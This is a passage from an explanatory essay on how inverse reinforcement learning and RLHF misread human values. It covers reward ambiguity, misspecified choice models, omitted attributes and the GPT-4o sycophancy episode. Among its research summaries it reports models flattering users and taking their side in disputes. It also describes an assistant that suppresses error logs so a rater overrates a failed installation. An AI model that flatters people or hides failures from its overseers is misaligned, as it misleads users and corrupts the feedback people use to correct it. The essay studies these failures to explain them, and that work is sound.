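The learner knows everything on the right-hand side of the equation except V. Cao and colleagues show that V can be any function of the state, and that each choice of V gives exactly one reward function that fits the policy. If two reward functions fit the same policy, subtracting one equation from the other leaves Φ(s) − γ · E[Φ(s′)], where Φ is the difference between their V's. So the altered reward functions above are the only ones that fit.

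Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With 10 states and 3 actions, there are 30 rewards to find. The three probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 20 independent numbers. That leaves 10 unknowns, one for each state.

In the messaging example, users may simply enjoy the private app, by 2 a month. Or they may find it a nuisance that costs them 7 a month, and put up with it because a month of private messages gives them peace of mind worth 10 the month after. With γ = 0.9, the nuisance and the later peace of mind are together worth 0.9 × 10 − 7 = 2 when they choose, so their behaviour is the same. (Here Φ is 10 for anyone who used the private app last month and 0 for everyone else.)

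Despite this ambiguity, all the reward functions that fit agree on how much better one policy is than another, as long as the world stays the same. This is because the additions and subtractions of Φ cancel over a long sequence of actions, except for the Φ of the starting state, which doesn't depend on what the person does. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, use this agreement to compare policies without finding the true reward. They use ln π(a | s) in its place, which is the formula above with V set to zero. Their method can estimate how much worse off people would be if a platform removed one of its options.

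The comparison is no longer reliable if the effects of actions or the discount factor change. Suppose that after a data breach, using the private app no longer brings peace of mind. People who enjoy the app still get 2 a month from it, while those who put up with it now get −7. We can't tell from people's past choices which group they belong to.

### Assumptions that select one reward function

Researchers who need a single reward function add a normalization, an assumption that selects one of those that fit. Economists often choose an anchor action in each state and treat its reward as known, usually zero. In John Rust's 1987 model of bus maintenance, for example, Kang takes replacing the engine as the anchor. With the anchor's reward set to zero, the formula becomes

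V(s) = γ · E[V(s′)] − ln π(anchor | s)

This gives one equation for each unknown V(s), and there is only one solution. If people rarely choose the anchor in some state, −ln π is large, and the learner infers that the state offers something much better than the anchor.

This assumes that the anchor is worth the same in every state. For messaging, a natural anchor is using no app, but being cut off is worse for someone whose family lives abroad than for someone whose friends live next door. If the learner assigns both people a reward of zero for using no app, it will still reproduce their current choices, but it may be wrong about what they would choose if the apps changed.

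Another common normalization sets the average reward across actions in each state to zero. This removes anything that all the actions have in common. If every app is private, for example, the learned reward function will omit the value of privacy. Researchers can also fix the long-run value of a reference policy, such as always keeping the current app, but this assumes they know what that policy is worth from every state.

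Van der Laan and colleagues show that all of these normalizations fix the average reward of some reference policy in each state. They point out that researchers could measure this average with separate data that records rewards directly. The normalization would then be based on evidence, much like the independent benchmarks economists use to calculate a recovered share.

Some machine-learning methods assume instead that reward depends only on the state. Kang examines one such method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Justin Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017. He concludes that it recovers the reward only if that assumption is true, each action has a predictable result, the data cover a well-connected set of states, and training reaches an exact optimum. A reward that depends only on the state also can't include a penalty for moving to a new app, unless having just moved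 is treated as a separate state.

### When the choice model is wrong

No normalization helps if people don't choose the way the learner assumes. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out which wrong assumptions about how people choose still leave the inferred reward usable, given unlimited data. Their looser standard for "usable" requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, and their stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

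They examined three models of choice. In the optimality model, people always take a best action. In the Boltzmann model, people usually take better actions, and the value of each action is calculated as if they will act optimally afterwards. In the maximum-entropy model, which the formulas above use, people also get a bonus for varying their choices.

| Model the learner assumes | Mistakes that leave the best policies right | Mistakes that leave the full ranking right |
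|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any, if people take every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum entropy | No simple rule | A wrong weight on the bonus |

A wrong discount factor or a wrong account of what actions lead to can make the inferred best policies wrong under all three models. This is worrying because, as Skalse and Abate note, researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. But their results require an exact match between the inferred and true best policies. They expect a slightly wrong discount factor to cause only small errors, though they didn't prove it.

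The messaging app example meets the looser standard, because most users choose privacy despite the cost of moving and the learner correctly infers that they like it. If the cost of moving were 2.5, only 38% would choose the private app, and the learner would wrongly infer that users dislike privacy. Even when the learner gets the direction of a preference right, it can be badly wrong about the size. Its estimate of 0.5 correctly predicts what other users would do if offered the same move, but it understates what they would lose if their current app stopped being private.

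Letting the learner estimate the cost of moving as well would not fix the problem, because the data show only that privacy is worth 0.5 more than the cost of moving. Privacy could be worth 2 and moving cost 1.5, or privacy could be worth 0.5 and moving cost nothing. A learner that prefers simple explanations will choose the second. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes a more general result, which Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018. If a learner infers people's values and their way of choosing from the same behaviour, and favours the simplest combination, some of the answers it could reach will always be useless.

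Including the cost still helps, because a learner without a strong preference for simplicity will then be uncertain instead of confidently wrong. Skalse and Abate also cite 2021 experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which more accurate models of human behaviour reduced errors in the inferred reward.

### Ignorance, long-term plans and overlooked options

In 2017, Steinhardt and Evans described several ways a learner can misjudge people by misunderstanding their circumstances. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes they knew it was closed may conclude that they wanted a walk. Inferring from house prices that buyers don't mind floods is the same mistake if those buyers have never seen the flood map.

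They also simulated a procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. One learner assumed she acted sensibly apart from random noise. After six days, it assigned a very high probability to the task being worth less to her than the effort. When she did the work, its estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because it now attributed all her behavior to noise. Another learner allowed for the possibility that Alice gave extra weight to immediate costs, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring about the task.

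Long-term plans are easy to misread because companies mostly have short records of many people. A website's logs may show a student reading course notes every evening but not the exam she passes or the job she gets. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could do better, but a small error in how it models the plan could make it less accurate than the model that wrongly assumes the person enjoys the task.

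*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a three-state model to show that a learner that mistakes a means for an end can do a lot of damage. To illustrate the model, suppose an ordinary day is worth 0 to a student, a day of revision −1, and passing an exam 20. After each exam, 100 ordinary days pass on average before she can revise for the next. Her best policy is to revise for one day and then take the exam, which earns 19 every 102 days, or about 0.19 a day.

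Suppose a learner treats revision as worth 1 in itself because it so often leads to something good. Under the learned reward, endless revision earns 1 a day, while taking exams earns 21 / 102, or about 0.21. An AI system that maximizes the learned reward will have the student revise forever. Her true reward is then −1 a day, the worst possible result.

Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of this confusion, however slight, has the same effect if the final reward is large enough and the chances to earn it are rare enough. The ambiguity in Φ is harmless by comparison, because anything it adds in one state is subtracted on the way there, whereas a learner that confuses means with ends adds the value of good prospects without an offsetting subtraction. The theorem covers only the three-state model, though they also give examples of more realistic settings with the same features.

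People may also choose from fewer options than the learner assumes. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she notices only its flashy packaging. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger packet will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Similarly, if users could switch messaging apps without difficulty but half of them had never heard of the private one, only 44% would choose it. A learner that assumed they all knew about it would estimate the value of privacy at −0.24, although everyone who did know about it valued its privacy at 2.

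Freedman and colleagues tested such mistakes in simulations where a demonstrator crosses a grid with patches of lava to reach a goal with a reward of 2. The demonstrator picks the best route it knows, but the robot has a different list of the routes the demonstrator could have taken. When the best route was on both lists, the robot lost almost no reward on average because of the mistake.

When the demonstrator didn't know the best route and the robot assumed it did, the average loss was 0.23 if the robot's list included every route the demonstrator knew and 2.06 if it left some out. In the worst cases, the demonstrator's route was the worst one on the robot's list, so the robot concluded that the demonstrator wanted to spend as long as possible in the lava.

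Freedman and colleagues suggest designers err on the side of assuming too many options. That makes the worst errors less likely, but the robot in the peanut example assumed too many options and still got the shopper's tastes wrong. The simulations mostly used random lists, so the average losses don't show how large the losses from real human oversights would be.

### What an optimizer does with a missing value

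An underestimate does more harm when an AI system acts on it. Suppose a system uses the learned values to redesign the private app. It could add automatic summaries of long chats, worth 1 to each user, but only if the company can read the messages. Because the learned value of privacy is 0.5, the system calculates a gain of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 per user and adds the summaries. Each user who stays actually loses 1, giving up privacy worth 2 for summaries worth 1. The system would make the same mistake with any feature worth between 0.5 and 2 that replaced privacy.

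The users' reaction will seem to confirm that the system was right. Moving to another private app would be worth 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 to them after the cost of moving, while staying is worth 1. With a gap of 0.5, 62% will stay, the share the learned values predict. Good predictions therefore don't show that a learner has found people's values. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment were available. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour well, but he may smoke only because he is addicted.

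If a law had already made every app private, the result would depend on how the learner handled uncertainty. A learner that still assigned equal probability to every value from 0 to 4 would estimate privacy's value at 2 and reject the redesign. But engineers might leave privacy out of the model, since it had never affected anyone's choice. The system would then give up privacy for anything with a positive value.

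Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general result about such omissions. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world that compete for limited resources, and an AI system has an objective that includes only some of them. If the system keeps increasing its score on that objective until it settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. Otherwise, the system could reduce an omitted attribute further and use the resources to increase one that its objective includes.

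They illustrate the model with a social media feed that has four attributes: ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The feed's true value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose none can be negative, and the system gives full weight to revenue and engagement but may give less to diversity and well-being.

| Weight on diversity and well-being | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | True value |
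|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.25 | 6.9 | 1.7 | 17.1 |
| 0 | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 |

A weight of 0.25 corresponds to the recovered share in the messaging example. At that weight, the feed loses about a seventh of its best possible value. A feed that leaves out diversity and well-being entirely loses about twice as much.

The damage from ignoring diversity and well-being may not show at first. Suppose a feed starts with 1 each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, which gives it a true value of 16. As the system increases revenue and engagement together and ignores the other two, the true value rises to 20 before falling to 14.1.

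Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if attributes can fall far enough and no achievable gain in some attributes can make up for ever-greater losses in another. The result depends on competition for resources. If providing privacy used no resources and did not interfere with anything else, a system that ignored privacy would gain nothing by removing it.

### What more varied choices can recover

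Data from people in different circumstances can correct some of these errors. Suppose the learner also observes people who started out on the private app. Leaving would cost them both their privacy and 1.5 for the move, so staying is better by 3.5, and 97% stay. A learner that ignores the cost of moving would now infer a value of 0.5 from one group and 3.5 from the other, a clear sign that something is missing from its model. Once it includes the cost, it has two equations:

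value − cost = 0.5

value + cost = 3.5

The solution is a value of 2 and a cost of 1.5, both correct. But this assumes that the two groups have the same tastes, and people who already use a private app probably care more about privacy. If they valued it at 3, the learner would infer a value of 2.5 and a cost of 2, which are wrong for both groups.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version. If two groups share the same reward function but differ in their discount factors or in what their actions lead to, their policies together usually determine the reward function, up to a constant. This holds when any change to the rewards, other than adding the same amount to all of them, would alter at least one group's behaviour. When the two environments are very similar, small errors in the observed behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

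A deadline can have the same effect as a second environment, because people act differently with one day left than with ten. Cao and colleagues, extending work by Kuno Kim and others, show that observing someone up to a deadline can be enough if the rewards don't change over time and the learner knows what the final state is worth. Observing Alice up to a deadline would not help much, because she doesn't treat future costs as consistently as their model requires.

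The constant that remains unknown can hide something important, such as the whole value of privacy when every app in both environments is private.

Laidlaw and Russell showed in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) that uncertainty can make values easier to infer. For example, nobody would quarantine a traveller whom a perfect test had cleared, so that decision doesn't reveal how people weigh freedom against public health. But if a government quarantines travellers once their chance of infection reaches 10%, it is treating a missed infection as nine times as bad as an unnecessary quarantine.

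An observer who knows the probabilities only has to find the threshold at which the decisions change. To locate it to within ε with probability 1 − δ, the observer needs at most about

ln(2/δ) / (p · ε)

decisions, where p measures how common cases close to the threshold are. If the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then p = 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find the threshold to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If every case is clear-cut, p is zero and no amount of data will do.

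The method can also work when people don't use all the evidence they have. Laidlaw and Russell give the example of an emergency doctor who considers only blood pressure and heart rate when deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. If the observer knows this, the same number of decisions is enough. If the observer has to work out what the doctor is ignoring, the observer needs many more decisions and further assumptions.

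Choices involving risk could reveal how much users value privacy even if every app is private. Suppose privacy is worth 2 to users, and they can turn on a backup service worth 1 that has some chance of exposing their messages. Leaving aside random variation in their choices, they will accept the service as long as that chance is below 50%, because at 50% the expected loss of privacy equals the benefit of the backup. An observer who knows the backup is worth 1 and finds this threshold can infer that privacy is worth 2.

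But the observer must know what risk the users think they are taking. If users believe exposure is half as likely as it really is, they will accept any risk short of certainty, and the observer will conclude that privacy is worth at most 1. The recovered share is then at most 0.5. House prices understated the value of clean air for the same reason, because residents underestimated the differences in smog.

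## What raters and users leave out in reinforcement learning from human feedback

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the language models behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The people who tried the update before its release had liked it, which was one reason OpenAI went ahead.

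People can rate a chatbot's answers without moving house or changing jobs, so the moving costs that distort rents and wages don't distort their feedback. But they can still approve of an answer when they can't see its faults, or when its harm comes later or falls on somebody else.

### The signals behind the GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates a model. Engineers first train the model on examples of ideal answers. They then give it prompts, score its answers on several reward signals, and adjust it to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules, and whether users like it.

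The April update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

A small change in weights can make a flattering answer score higher than an honest one. Suppose the honest answer scores 6 on the main signal and 4 on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, while the flattering one scores 5 and 7. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, by 5.6 to 5.4. At 70%, the two totals are reversed.

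Before the release, OpenAI compared the new model with the old one on a small number of users. The new model did well on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the product. It also did well on automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

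All of the user signals came soon after the answer. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to advice to quit her job records how it felt to read, months before she can know whether it was good. OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In its later account, it added tests for sycophancy before each release and an optional trial phase for users, and committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when users in the trial like the model.

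These accounts are good evidence of what OpenAI measured but weaker evidence of what caused the flattery. The company called its explanation an early assessment and published no figures for the separate signals. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, which OpenAI says can make sycophancy worse in some cases.

### Do people prefer flattering answers?

Controlled experiments can isolate flattery from the other changes in a model update. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how common flattery is. Across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In a set of disputes where members of an online forum had judged the user to be in the wrong, the models sided with the user 51% of the time.

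They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. Those whose actions it endorsed felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or make amends. They also rated the answers about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use the chatbot again. The effects on participants' judgement were larger in the other two experiments, where they imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply.

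The comparison chatbot in these experiments disapproved of what people had done, so some of the gap in ratings may come from a dislike of criticism. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) also included a neutral chatbot. In one experiment, 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without labels and in random order. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. In a separate experiment, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot found it no more informative than the neutral one.

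Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who had a chatbot talked with it every other day. Participants with the sycophantic chatbot felt better after their conversations than those with the neutral one, but they were less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). A rating at the end of each conversation would have recorded only the benefit. The difference in satisfaction was small, though, and the participants didn't spend less time with others.

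The evidence is different for practical tasks. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each, drawn from 30 tasks such as investing money, forecasting share prices and giving to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with an ordinary chatbot, some discussed it with a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic, and some didn't discuss it with anyone.

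The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. Even so, talking to the chatbot moved people away from their initial leanings, reducing the gap between the two sides by 0.22 standard deviations. It also made their answers more accurate in tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected the gap to widen. The more sycophantic chatbot did not significantly change the gap, and participants found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

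Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, help explain why people prefer flattery in one experiment but not in another. They gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a different answer, the model was accurate 59.6% of the time with no special instructions, 81.9% when told to put accuracy first, and 8.7% when told to agree. In two experiments with about 200 people each, participants discussed policy or got feedback on emails they had written. They rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they didn't rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one.

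People may therefore like about as much agreement as current chatbots provide, and rate an answer lower if it agrees noticeably less. Each version in Naveed and Fain's experiments had only about 50 participants, so the experiments could have missed a moderate preference for more flattery. Personal conflicts may also differ from policy questions, because people have more reason to want someone on their side in those conflicts.

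Naveed and Fain also cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other trait they wanted from AI. The ratings from Naveed and Fain's own participants don't show that this stated preference is false, because a person can want both truth and respect, and a single satisfaction score combines the two. If a blunt correction gains a point for accuracy and loses two for tone, the training data records only that the rater preferred the other answer.

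### How training turns a slight preference into a habit

Training can make a model far more sycophantic than its raters' preferences would suggest. In RLHF, the ideal trained model gives answer y with a probability proportional to

p₀(y) · exp(r(y) / τ)

Here p₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives answer y, r(y) is the learned reward, and τ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. A smaller τ gives the reward more influence.

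Suppose the original model agrees with a user's mistaken opinion half the time, and raters choose the agreeing answer in 55% of comparisons. The learned reward for agreeing is then higher by ln(0.55 / 0.45), or 0.2. If τ is 0.1, the trained model will agree with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−0.2 / 0.1)) ≈ 0.88

A slight preference among the raters has become the model's usual behaviour. But by the same arithmetic, if raters spotted the mistake often enough to make the reward for the correct answer 0.3 higher, the trained model would agree with the user only 5% of the time.

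*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this effect in general. According to the summary in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), whether agreement rises or falls depends on the covariance between agreement and learned reward across the original model's answers. In the simplest case, agreement starts to rise if the agreeing answers have a higher average reward than the others. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* also cites an analysis of existing human comparisons, which found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views.

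*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes a training method that stops agreement from rising above its original level while changing the trained model as little as possible. The method can't remove sycophancy that the original model already had.

### Raters who see only part of the work

A rater can read the whole of a flattering answer, but often sees only a summary when a model browses the web or runs commands on a computer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what RLHF learns from raters who see only part of what the model did.

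In their main example, an assistant installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a package that needs those drivers. The rater sees only a log. The assistant can run the CUDA installation normally, or add an instruction that suppresses error messages. If the installation fails with its errors suppressed, the log looks the same as if the assistant had stopped after installing the drivers.

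Installing the drivers is worth 1 to the rater. A successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5, or 6 if the assistant hid the failure. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. If the rater sees only the driver installation in the log, she thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant hid a failure, so she values that log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 6) = −2. She values a visible failure at 1 − 5 = −4, so the assistant gets a better rating by hiding the failure.

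| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value the rater sees |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Installs CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

RLHF trains the assistant to hide errors, even though the rater dislikes hidden errors more than visible ones. Showing errors would earn the better rating only if the rater were more than 83% sure that a log with no visible errors meant a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues call hiding errors this way deceptive inflation, because the assistant scores well by making the rater overestimate its work.

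Too much suspicion causes the opposite problem. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time and the rater is 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. The assistant should stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1, but the rater values that log at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with errors visible is worth only −2.5, yet the rater prefers it. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, because the assistant does worse work to show that it isn't hiding anything. They prove that when each outcome always produces the same log, any inferior behaviour that scores higher under RLHF than the best behaviour must involve at least one of these two problems.

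The learner might do better if it knew what the rater could see. Let G(s) be the return, meaning the total reward, of a sequence of events s, and let B(s | o) be the probability the rater assigns to s after observing o. Her estimate of the return is

(B · G)(o) = Σ_s B(s | o) · G(s)

She compares two logs according to these estimates, using the Boltzmann choice model. Lang and colleagues prove that another return function G̃ would produce exactly the same feedback if and only if

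G̃ = G + G′ + c

where c is a constant and G′ meets two conditions. Some reward function must be able to produce it, and the rater's estimate of it must be zero for every log she could see. They call the set of all such G′ the ambiguity. The reason is that feedback depends only on differences between the rater's estimates, and adding G′ leaves every estimate unchanged.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. If the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely, her feedback reveals only that success is worth 10 on average. Success is actually worth 10 in both cases, but her feedback would be the same if it were worth 20 with errors suppressed and 0 with errors shown. A learner that adopted those values would calculate that hiding errors is worth 8 on average and showing them −1.5. Unlike the ambiguity in inverse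 reinforcement learning, this ambiguity can change which policy is best even if the world stays the same.

If the rater sees everything, G′ must be zero and her feedback determines the return up to a constant. Even if she sees only part of what happened, comparisons between other logs can supply the missing information and remove the ambiguity.

Lang and colleagues tested both kinds of learner on a simulated rater in four cases, two with CUDA and two with a similar installation task. The ordinary learner never found the best policy. The learner that modelled what the rater saw found it in every case except the CUDA one with the 50% chances, a failure they attribute to the remaining ambiguity. Some ambiguity also remained in one of the three successful cases, and they attribute that success to luck.

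The test shows that modelling the rater's view can help, but the researchers gave the learner her exact beliefs, which nobody knows for a real rater. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. A learner that badly misjudges what people believed will still misjudge what they value, as with the smog readings in China.

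### When raters want different things

Even raters who see everything may disagree, and RLHF usually pools their comparisons without recording who made them. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the learner's data, such as the rater's income, her health or the instructions she received.

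They proved that pooling such comparisons amounts to a Borda count, a voting method that ranks each option by its average share of votes against the others. The proof is easiest to see when raters compare every pair of answers equally often. The rewards that best fit the pairwise comparison model then satisfy, for each answer i,

Σ_j 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j))) = Σ_j (share of raters who prefer i to j)

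The left side is larger for answers with higher rewards, and the right side is the Borda count, so the rewards rank the answers in the same order as their Borda counts.

A Borda count depends mostly on how many people prefer an answer and only weakly on how much they care. Suppose someone asks a chatbot what to take for a headache. One answer recommends ibuprofen, and the other adds a warning for people with kidney disease. For 80% of raters the warning is clutter, and they prefer the short answer by 1. The other 20% are at risk and prefer the warning by 10. With β = 1, the share of comparisons that the short answer wins is

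0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.00005 ≈ 0.58

The learned reward is about 0.34 higher for the short answer, even though that answer is worse by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 when averaged over everyone. If the warning mattered a hundred times as much to the people at risk, the short answer would still win 58% of comparisons. Rents can likewise fail to reflect what matters greatly to a small minority.

The result also depends on which other answers raters compare. Suppose 55% of raters prefer the short answer to the one with a warning, and 45% prefer the one with the warning. The short answer gets the higher reward. Now suppose raters also see a badly worded version of the warning, which everyone likes less than the original but which the 45% still prefer to the short answer. The short answer wins 55% of its comparisons on average. The original warning wins 45% against the short answer and 100% against the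 badly worded version, or 72.5% on average, so it now gets the highest reward, though nobody's preferences have changed.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed estimating a range of rewards for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that raters disagree about the answer or apply different standards, so a cautious system can avoid that answer.

Recording who made each comparison would help too, because the learner could estimate each group's preferences separately before averaging them. Very strong preferences would still be hard to measure. Someone who prefers the warning by 10 will choose the short answer only about once in 22,000 comparisons, so a few hundred comparisons are too few to distinguish a preference of 10 from one of 20.

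Raters could instead report how strongly they feel, but they would then have a reason to exaggerate. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies rules under which nobody gains by misreporting. One such rule is to hold a separate vote on each decision the system faces. These votes ignore how strongly people feel, which removes the incentive to exaggerate but means that the people with kidney disease would lose again.

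### What Twitter users engaged with and what they wanted

OpenAI also consulted usage data before releasing its update. Social media platforms have used such data for longer. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports a 2023 audit by Smitha Milli and colleagues of Twitter's ranking algorithm, which selected posts that users were likely to engage with, for example by replying or sharing.

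For each participant, the researchers collected the posts that Twitter's algorithm had chosen and the posts that person would have seen in a feed of the latest posts from accounts they followed. They showed participants both sets in random order and asked about each post, including whether they wanted to see posts like it. This let the researchers compare the two feeds for the same person without Twitter's cooperation.

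The algorithm showed people more emotional posts, especially angry ones and ones hostile to the other political side. Participants said that its political posts made them feel worse about their opponents. They generally preferred the algorithm's choices to the simple feed, but not its political posts. Engagement was therefore a reasonable guide to what people wanted in general, but a poor guide to what they wanted on politics.

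Suppose a user replies to 5% of the posts that infuriate her and 1% of the posts she is glad to have read. A learner that treats each reply as a choice in the Boltzmann model will estimate that an infuriating post has a reward about 1.7 higher than one she is glad to have read. But she may be replying because she thinks the post is wrong, and she may wish she had never seen it.

Milli and colleagues also looked at what would happen if Twitter ranked posts by users' stated preferences. The feed would contain less anger and hostility but might also show people fewer posts from the other political side. Someone who wants both a pleasant feed and a well-informed public may not get the second by saying which posts she wants to see.

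### What labs can do that housing markets can't

Rents and wages are by-products of other people's decisions, but a lab can design the choices it learns from. It can design them to reveal some of the values that ordinary feedback misses.

A rater pays nothing for the answer she prefers, so a rich rater's choice counts no more than a poor rater's, which is an advantage over house prices. But without a price, she has little reason to think carefully, and her choice shows little about how much she cares. Researchers can give raters a stake in their choices. Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants whether they wanted to use the same chatbot again for a later decision, and their answers could affect which one they got. Demand for the more sycophantic chatbot was somewhat lower, although the difference was significant only at the 10% level.

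A lab can also ask the same person to rate a response again later. A user who liked the advice to confront her boss could rate it again after a month, once she knows how the conversation went. Later ratings can reflect consequences that users could not have known about at first. But they are harder to collect, because many users will not reply, and harder to interpret, because the outcome depends on more than the advice.

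Showing raters more is a direct remedy for partial observation, much as showing house hunters flood scores led some of them to look at safer homes. If the rater in the CUDA example could see the suppressed errors, the model would no longer earn a better rating by hiding a failure. However, reading everything a model did may take hours. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few evaluations by people who see everything with many by people who don't. They also suggest letting raters question the model about what it did, but raters would then need a way to check that its answers are true.

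Designers can ask people to make comparisons that no market offers. If every messaging app is private, they can still ask people to compare a private app with one that isn't, although the answers will be hypothetical. They can also separate features that usually occur together. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied how warm and human-like an answer sounded separately from whether it endorsed the participant's behaviour in a dispute. The endorsement changed participants' judgement of the dispute, but the warmth had no significant effect. This suggests that a chatbot could sound kind without telling people they were right.

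None of this helps if the wrong people are giving the feedback. When a chatbot tells someone that he owes his sister no apology, only he can rate the answer. Cheng and colleagues asked participants in the imagined disputes to write to the other person. About 75% of those who had read a critical answer apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. The sister's loss doesn't lower the flattering answer's rating, just as harm to villagers downwind of a polluted town doesn't lower the town's rents. Nobody can make the villagers bid for flats in a town where they don't want to live, but a lab can recruit people to judge the answer from the sister's side.

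### How much current models depend on ratings

Wojtowicz and colleagues (2026) call RLHF the standard approach to aligning AI systems with human preferences. They note that developers use people's comparisons either to fit a reward model or to train the language model directly. Lang and colleagues show that, under partial observation, both methods create the same incentive to hide errors.

But developers don't train models on ratings alone. The training that OpenAI described in 2025 already combined several reward signals, and Rawat discusses feedback from other AI systems and training on written principles alongside human comparisons. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer, so developers can reward correctness without asking a rater. OpenAI doesn't give the weight of each signal in either of its accounts, so we can't calculate what share of a model's behaviour comes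 from ratings.

Tests of recent models give some indirect evidence. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and there was no clear trend between older and newer models. In Naveed and Fain's tests, an instruction to put accuracy first raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy under pressure by 22 percentage points, so the model could have stood by far more of its correct answers than it did by default. Training on human approval is a plausible reason why it didn't, but the tests can't separate the effect of that training from the effects of other parts, such as the text the model first learned from.

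Models probably depend most on people's opinions in areas such as personal advice, where no program can check the answer. Cheng and colleagues found that in conversations about personal advice, people rated flattering answers more highly and became less willing to make amends.

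## Proposals to learn values from more than choices

Labs can pay for better ratings, but some values affect neither ratings nor choices. In the messaging example, privacy becomes such a value once a law makes every app private. Suppose the law is so old that nobody alive has ever had to choose between apps with and without privacy. An AI system is now considering adding the automatic summaries, which would require an exception to the law so that the company could read the messages. Users would again lose privacy worth 2 for summaries worth 1. The system would need some way to learn this before adding them.

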